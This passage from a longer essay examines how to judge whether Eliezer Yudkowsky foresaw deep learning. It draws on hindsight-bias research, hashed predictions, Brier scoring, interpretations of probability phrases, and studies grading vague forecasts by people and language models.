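People also misremember in a fairly predictable direction. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described an experiment in which students read about fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, then gave probabilities for four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Fischhoff didn't tell one group how the fighting had ended, and he told each of four other groups that a different one of these outcomes had happened.

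Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average, while those who read the same passage but believed the British had won gave it 57%. A false ending had a similar effect. Students who believed the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38%, compared with 21% among those who didn't know the ending. When Fischhoff told other participants to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, they still favored the ending he had given them. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was.

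In odds, 34% is about 0.51 to 1 and 57% is about 1.34 to 1. Hearing the ending therefore raised the students' estimates as much as a piece of evidence 2.6 times as likely to appear before a British victory as before any other outcome. They had no such evidence, since they had all read the same passage.

These students were estimating what they would have thought. In another study published that year, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested memory by asking people to recall the probabilities they had given for events on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When people believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

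Everyone now arguing about how people viewed neural networks in 2008 knows that the networks later succeeded. Hindsight bias should therefore make people remember themselves, and perhaps those they admire, as more open to neural networks than they were. Yudkowsky's admission that GPT-4 surprised him goes against this tendency, so it deserves more trust than an equally vague claim that he had expected its success. Sabien's memory of an agnostic Yudkowsky and Gwern's memory of having always understood him to think that connectionism might work someday both fit the tendency. Either memory could be accurate, but they do little to settle the question without a text from the time.

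The same bias may also affect the critics. People who know that networks succeeded can easily feel that any sensible person would have predicted it, and that a joke about earthworms was obviously foolish. Gwern, who also conceded having been wrong about the timing, recalled that networks in 2008 seemed a colossally long way from anything impressive. This recollection also dates from the 2020s, but it runs against the bias, which would have made the networks' success seem more predictable.

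Ordinary forgetting is enough to explain Bouchard's mistake. Fischhoff's experiment doesn't explain it particularly well, because hindsight bias mostly distorts people's sense of how likely an outcome was, and she was remembering what somebody else had said.

### A forecast kept secret?

Even if neither the old texts nor later memories show that Yudkowsky foresaw deep learning, a defender can still suggest that he foresaw it and kept quiet. The defender who argued with Turner about the 2007 essay claimed only that worries about safety would probably have kept Yudkowsky quiet if he had foreseen it. If that is right, his silence is weak evidence about his ability as a forecaster.

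People at MIRI do sometimes withhold information for this reason. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, Sabien confirmed that the institute had stopped publishing research by default years earlier because it feared speeding up progress towards superintelligence. There is less reason to think that this fear determined what Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks in the 2000s. In 2002 he published his own theory of how to build a general AI, which he thought more promising than networks. In the 2006 chapter he listed networks among the most powerful techniques of the day, which he would have been unlikely to do if he was trying to keep people from noticing them.

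Yudkowsky also had a good opportunity to mention a secret forecast in his 2021 discussion with Ngo, when deep learning was already famous and he no longer had a reason to hide one. Ngo asked whether he had made any advance predictions between about 2008 and 2015 of what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky answered, "not especially that come to mind?" and said that his view of the future didn't lead him to expect to know such things. Ngo was asking about abilities, not methods, so the answer doesn't quite rule out a private opinion about neural networks.

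The posts also don't fit well with the theory that Yudkowsky secretly expected neural networks to succeed. As Turner pointed out, someone who wants to hide a promising method can simply not mention it, but Yudkowsky's jokes drew attention to neural networks.

Turner's other point was that a hash would have let Yudkowsky keep a forecast secret and still get credit for it. Suppose Yudkowsky had written down in 2008 that large networks trained with gradient descent would reach AGI. He could have put the text through a hash function such as SHA-256, a US government standard since 2002, which turns a text of any length into a 64-character code. The same text always gives the same code, but changing a comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code. He could have posted the code on Overcoming Bias and revealed the text in 2023. Readers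 could then have hashed the text themselves and checked that the codes matched.

The text of a hashed prediction should include a long string of random characters, because otherwise anyone could guess a short prediction and check whether its hash matches the published code. A forecaster could also cheat by publishing a code for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of ten yes-or-no predictions, then revealing only the one that got all ten right. A hashed prediction is therefore convincing only if the author has published few of them or reveals them all.

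Both sides accepted that Yudkowsky can't receive credit for a secret forecast without something like a hashed prediction, but they disagreed about whether he should lose any credit for not having made one. Turner appealed to a rule of probability called conservation of expected evidence. If finding a hashed prediction would raise your opinion of a forecaster, then failing to find one must lower it, though perhaps only slightly.

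Suppose you start out 20% sure that Yudkowsky foresaw deep learning, and think that if he did, there was a 30% chance he would have published a hash and revealed it by now. If he didn't foresee it, there would be no such hash. When none turns up, the probability that he foresaw it becomes

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.15

The probability falls from 20% to about 15%. If you thought there was a 5% chance that he would publish a hashed prediction, it falls only to about 19%. Hardly anyone publishes hashed predictions, so their absence is weak evidence.

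The defender agreed that an ideal reasoner would make this adjustment, but thought people with limited time might keep score differently. One system takes points from everyone who didn't make a correct prediction and gives them to those who did. Another takes points only from people who made wrong predictions. The defender preferred the second, under which Yudkowsky would lose nothing for staying silent about deep learning.

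The second system is a fairer way to assign blame, since nobody can forecast everything. It is less useful for deciding whom to believe about the future of AI, because people who didn't foresee deep learning, even with a good excuse, have given no reason to trust them more on that subject. It also doesn't fully protect Yudkowsky from blame, since he wrote in 2008 that no one would succeed in designing AI without being able to explain how it would produce intelligence.

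## How to score vague and hedged claims

Anyone can score a forecast that includes an event, a date and a probability, such as "There is a 20% chance that a neural network will pass this exam by the end of 2030." In 2031, people can check whether a network passed. If the forecaster has given many events a 20% chance, people can also check whether about a fifth of them happened.

Old forecasts about technology seldom meet this standard. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes an attempt to learn from decades-old forecasts that yielded little, partly because so many were vague. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check, and was slightly too high. A 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 gives dates, but doesn't say how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. Few forecasters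 gave probabilities either, so their hit rates are hard to judge. Getting half right is a good result for someone who was 50% confident in each forecast, but a poor one for someone who was 90% confident.

Two of Yudkowsky's remarks about neural networks aren't forecasts. "Still no general intelligence" describes the past, and "I'm no fan of neurons" doesn't mention anything that could happen. His claim that no one would succeed in designing AI without being able to explain how it would produce intelligence is a forecast. It has no date, but it doesn't need one, because a single counterexample would refute it. Open Philanthropy points out that even a vague forecast is plainly wrong if it fails on every reasonable interpretation. This one nearly does, since it holds only if "designing" is read very strictly or if today's systems still don't count as AI in the sense he meant.

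### The number the scorer supplies

The most common way to score a probability is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

penalty = (probability − outcome)²

Suppose a sceptical remark from 2008 implied a specific probability that neural networks would reach general intelligence before any other method. The probabilities in this table are invented.

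| Chance given to neural networks | Penalty if they get there first | Penalty if another method does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 50% (a coin flip) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Neural networks are now so far ahead that most scorers would use the middle column. A scorer who reads the remark as contemptuous might enter 5% and give Yudkowsky a penalty of 0.90. Another who reads it as only impatient might enter 40% and give him 0.36. The penalties differ only because each scorer supplied a probability that Yudkowsky never stated.

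A high penalty also doesn't prove that a forecast was foolish. Someone who believes the chance is 20% and says so has an expected penalty of

0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16

which is lower than they would expect from stating any other number. If they are right about the chance, they will still get the 0.64 one time in five. Over hundreds of forecasts the bad luck evens out, but only one method can reach general intelligence first, and it can only do so once.

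The coin flip is a strange standard here too. It suits a question with two possible answers, but in 2008 people could have favoured neural networks, symbolic AI, probabilistic methods, evolution or copying the brain. Someone with no idea which would win might have given each of the five 20%, for a penalty of 0.64. The psychologist Philip Tetlock compared experts with a chimp throwing darts at the possible answers, and by that standard a sceptic who gave networks 20% did as well as the chimp. The scorer also partly chooses this standard, because dividing the field into ten methods instead of five would raise the chimp's penalty to 0.81.

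### What people mean by "likely"

People disagree about what ordinary probability words mean, which makes it harder to assign a number to a hedged claim. In *CAPphrase* (2026), Adam Kucharski used an online quiz to ask more than 5,000 people what percentage they would give each of 19 phrases, shown in random order. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated how much the answers varied. The last column below adds the Brier penalty for using each phrase about an event that then happened.

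| Phrase | Median answer | Range of the middle 80% of answers | Penalty if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–10% | 0.98 to 0.81 |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% | 0.90 to 0.49 |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% | 0.72 to 0.16 |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% | 0.56 to 0.04 |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% | 0.16 to 0.02 |

People who took the quiz disagreed most about "realistic possibility". In British intelligence reports, it is an official term for a 40–50% chance, as Kucharski notes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. Most of the quiz takers were native English speakers, and many were highly educated, so other readers might interpret the phrases differently.

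Professionals also disagree about what hedged phrases mean. Collins, in *Words of estimative probability*, describes how the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent took "serious possibility" to mean about a 65% chance of an attack. When he asked members of the Board of National Estimates what they thought it meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

People will probably disagree even more about what probability a joke about voodoo dolls implies than they do about these phrases, which are all at least meant to express one.

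### Getting a number out of a document

Researchers have found a fairly disciplined way to score vague claims. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012), Lehner, Michelson and colleagues took 14 documents about international politics, including two declassified US intelligence estimates, and listed 237 events that the documents seemed to forecast. Several readers estimated the probability each document gave to each event, ignoring their own opinions. Other people, who never saw the documents, judged whether the events had happened.

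Readers agreed reasonably well about which events a document made more or less probable, but some consistently gave higher numbers than others. One reader averaged 71% and another 62%. When two people judged whether the same event had happened, they agreed 79% of the time. Even so, the averaged probabilities were quite well calibrated, differing from the actual frequencies by about 11 percentage points on average. Studies in which analysts gave the numbers themselves had similar results.

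Lehner and colleagues give an example that closely resembles the problem with Yudkowsky. A 2007 intelligence estimate described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, which they turned into the forecast that Turkey would eliminate it. Three readers gave the forecast probabilities of 70%, 50% and 30%, and the two people who judged the outcome disagreed about whether it had happened. The original sentence described what Turkey wanted, so readers had to guess what its writers expected, just as they have to guess what Yudkowsky expected from his remarks about what he disliked.

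Somebody could try the same method on the posts of 2007 and 2008, but would have trouble finding readers who don't already know the outcome. Lehner and colleagues found no sign that readers who worked years after the events made the documents look more accurate than readers who worked beforehand. But hindsight bias is a much greater danger here, because what happened to neural networks is far better known than whether a 2006 forecast about Sudan came true.

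Sometimes a document contains enough clues to estimate the probability behind a hedged claim. In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century, though they wrote that they were not trying to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser (2016) evaluated the list anyway in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Kahn and Wiener had also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities from 17% to 83%. If everything on the main list was more likely than this, each item should have had a probability above 83%. An eight-member panel of experts later judged only about 45% of the main list accurate, so Kahn and Wiener had been badly overconfident.

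Yudkowsky was flatly pessimistic about symbolic AI and expected brain copying and evolution to work eventually, but he did not commit either way on neural networks. This counts against entering 1% for networks, as though he had been as pessimistic about them as he was about symbolic AI. Almost any other probability is still possible, because he gave no odds for anything. His comments also concern what would work eventually, so he could have been almost certain that evolution would work given enough computing power and still have thought it very unlikely to work first.

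### Turner's test with numbers

Turner's test avoids the need for a forecast by comparing how likely each quotation would be from someone who expected neural networks to work and from someone who didn't. The arithmetic is simple:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the quotation if he expected failure ÷ chance if he expected success)

Suppose a reader starts with even odds that Yudkowsky expected neural networks to fail, and thinks each of five quotations is twice as likely to come from someone who expected failure as from someone who didn't. If the quotations are independent, the odds become 2⁵ = 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. But if all five repeat one argument, then after reading the first, the reader should expect the others almost regardless of what Yudkowsky thought about networks' prospects. If each later quotation multiplies the odds by only 1.1, the odds become 2 × 1.1⁴, or about 2.9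 to 1, a probability of about 75%.

The lower figure is closer to the truth, because most of the quotations are criticisms of the same inference from brains to programs. The remark about ageing hippies is a rather different complaint, so it should count for more than a fifth repetition of that criticism would.

How someone found the quotations also matters. Suppose a writer who expects networks to fail mocks them in 10% of posts, and one who expects them to succeed does so in 5%, perhaps because their admirers are annoying. A critic searches 100 posts by one of these writers for five mocking remarks. If mockery in one post doesn't affect the chance of it in another, the critic will find five about 98% of the time with the first writer and 56% of the time with the second. Success is therefore only about 1.7 times as likely with the first writer, even though mockery is twice as likely in any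 one of that writer's posts. To better distinguish the two writers, the critic would have to report how many posts were searched and how many mocking remarks they contained.

Garfinkel's 2022 review of Yudkowsky's forecasting record had a similar omission. Garfinkel later wrote that it should have explained how the examples were chosen, because readers need to know this to judge how representative they are. The main examples were the first ones that came to Garfinkel's mind.

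Considering only two possible authors also leaves out a person who has no firm view on whether networks will work but is sick of hearing about them. If this person and someone who expects failure each have a 40% chance of writing the mocking posts, and someone who expects success has a 5% chance, a reader who starts with equal probabilities should end up at 47% for expecting failure, 47% for having no firm view and 6% for expecting success. With these invented numbers, the reader should think it quite unlikely that Yudkowsky foresaw deep learning, but has no basis for choosing between the other two descriptions.

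### Whether tone should count

One critic in the thread under Pope's objections complained that Yudkowsky often offers qualitative punditry instead of clear forecasts, which lets defenders find a sense in which he was right. The critic thought people should score the most obvious reading of what he wrote, because otherwise they can't tell whether to trust his judgement about AI safety. The critic compared his statements to claims early in the COVID-19 pandemic that masks don't work. Defenders of those claims can point out that cloth masks are poor and that many people wear masks badly, but the critic thought the claims should still count as wrong.

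The defender who argued with Turner had the opposite worry. The defender thought people often reduce Yudkowsky's opinions to a simpler set, judge the predictions that set would imply, and then hold him responsible for the result.

The critic's rule gives writers better incentives. If only explicit assertions count, anyone can keep a perfect record by mocking ideas without predicting how they will turn out. But someone has to decide which reading is the most obvious, and readers were already disagreeing about Yudkowsky's posts in 2008. A comparison between a neural network and an earthworm is harder to interpret than "Masks don't work," which has a fairly plain meaning.

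The rule could work if scorers gave several readers the whole passage, as Lehner and colleagues did, and counted only the predictions that nearly all of them found in it. The sentence about who would succeed in designing AI would probably pass this test, but the one about 30 years of "failing" probably wouldn't, because Yudkowsky refused to draw a conclusion from it in the next sentence.

Another check is to reverse the statement. A commenter on *Kurzweil's predictions*, a LessWrong discussion of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, suggested giving some graders a prediction and others its opposite, without telling them who had made it. The commenter expected the percentages who agreed with each to add up to more than 100, as happens with horoscopes. The reverse of Yudkowsky's claim, "People will design AI without being able to explain how it produces intelligence", looks much better in 2026 than the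 original. "I'm no fan of neurons" and its reverse, "I am a fan of neurons", are not forecasts, so neither is more accurate than the other.

### How graders scored Kurzweil

Kurzweil's predictions are much more definite than Yudkowsky's remarks, yet people still disagree about how accurate they were. In 1999 he published a long list of predictions for 2009. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he later judged 89 of 108 "entirely correct" and another 13 essentially correct, or 94% combined.

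In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) had volunteers grade 172 predictions from the same book on a five-point scale from true to false. Of the grades from nine volunteers, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A separate group, recruited through a volunteering site, graded more harshly, with 30% true and 57% false. Both groups' shares of true grades were far below Kurzweil's own figure, and they differed from each other by 12 percentage points.

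The totals of 108 and 172 come from different ways of counting predictions. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The grading exercise treated this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Under this method, a forecaster can earn a lot of points by attaching a safe prediction to each bold one. Other predictions were correlated, since faster chips would make several of them come true at once, so counting each one separately overstates the amount of independent evidence.

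In a 2020 follow-up, 34 volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019. They all agreed on only five, which they judged false. Many couldn't decide how to grade his statement that people would fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions. Someone objected that this had been obvious for centuries and wasn't a prediction.

Even when everyone agrees on the grades, the score depends on how much credit a partial hit gets. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its score is 48% if partial hits get no credit and 57% if they get half.

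### Language models as graders

Grading hundreds of old predictions is tedious, so people have started using language models to do it. *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used GPT-5.1 in December 2025 to grade the comments in 930 discussions from December 2015. The model researched what had happened since and gave commenters grades from A+ to F. This took about an hour and cost $58. Karpathy found the first analysis better and more detailed than grading by hand, but didn't report a comparison with independent graders.

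*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) compared a person's grades with an AI model's. The person spent about an hour grading a scenario for 2022 to 2026 that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had written in 2021, and judged over half of the predictions up to 2024 completely correct. OpenAI's o3-mini then graded the predictions for 2022 and 2023. On a scale from 0 to 2, its grades differed from the person's by 0.75 on average. Giving every prediction a 1 would have produced about the same average difference, 0.74. The model also invented dates for some predictions and graded one for 2030, which was still in the future.

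O3-mini had no web search and is now an old model, so a model from late 2026 would probably do much better. Better models won't necessarily solve the problem with Yudkowsky's posts, though, because it is harder to work out what the posts claimed than what happened. Lehner and colleagues had one group of people interpret a document and another check what happened. Karpathy asked the model to do both at once, in effect "with benefit of hindsight", and a grader who already knows the outcome may read it into the text. A current language model has also probably read many of the arguments about Yudkowsky, so one trained only on text from before 2009 would be a more suitable reader.

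Other projects have used Claude to grade *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay about the approach of AGI. For *How did Leo do?* (2026), Claude checked the essay's main claims against the evidence available in March 2026, and Google's Gemini criticized the results. A later scorecard, also called *Situational Awareness* and made with Claude's help, warned that scorecards tend to neglect strategic claims that may matter more, because concrete predictions are the easiest to grade. A scorecard for Yudkowsky would have the same bias, since it would include his early dates for superhuman AI but might leave out what he said about neural networks entirely.

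### Whether silence should cost anything

If the posts contain no forecast about neural networks, a scorer has to decide how to score the omission. The defender who argued with Turner preferred to take points only from people who had predicted wrongly. Suppose that in 2008 one researcher gave neural networks a 60% chance of reaching AGI first, a second gave them 10%, and a third made no forecast. If neural networks do reach AGI first, the Brier penalties for the first two are 0.16 and 0.81. If the third receives no penalty, they do better than the first researcher, who was right.

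A scorer can avoid this by entering a default forecast, such as 50%, for anyone who stays silent. The third researcher then gets 0.25, a worse score than that of the person who predicted it but much better than that of the person who dismissed it.

One commenter on Garfinkel's review argued that most people with cleaner records than Yudkowsky's have them only because they never made any big claims, and that anyone breaking new ground will have a mixed record. But under the defender's rule, silence doesn't lower a score, so those quiet people all outscore him, a result his admirers might not like. Anyone who wants to credit him for speaking up about AI risk when others didn't has to accept that silence can count against a writer, including his own silence about how far neural networks would go.

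Garfinkel answered that whether Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker is a separate question from whether people should give his probabilities unusual weight. The distinction is useful because a person can be the first to notice a danger and still be poor at estimating how large it is, and a Brier score measures only the estimates.

### What other researchers expected in 2008

None of these scores means much unless we know how hard the question was. Muehlhauser couldn't say whether 45% was a good result for Kahn and Wiener because nobody had asked other experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations. Some of the innovations might have seemed obvious at the time, and others absurd.

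Suppose Yudkowsky would have given neural networks a 10% chance of reaching AGI first, for a penalty of 0.81. If the typical AI researcher in 2008 would have given them 5%, the typical penalty is 0.90, and he did slightly better than his field. If the typical researcher would have said 30%, the typical penalty is 0.49, and Yudkowsky's is about 65% higher. These numbers are invented as well, and nobody seems to have run a survey that could replace them. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts contradicted one another. But a predicted date doesn't show which method the forecaster expected to produce AI.

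People remember Legg's 2009 forecast partly because it turned out well, so it can't represent the opinion of the field. In any large group that disagrees about the future, somebody will be right. A fairer comparison would use a random sample of AI researchers from 2008. Readers could infer a probability from what each of them wrote before 2012, using the same rules about tone and silence that they apply to Yudkowsky.
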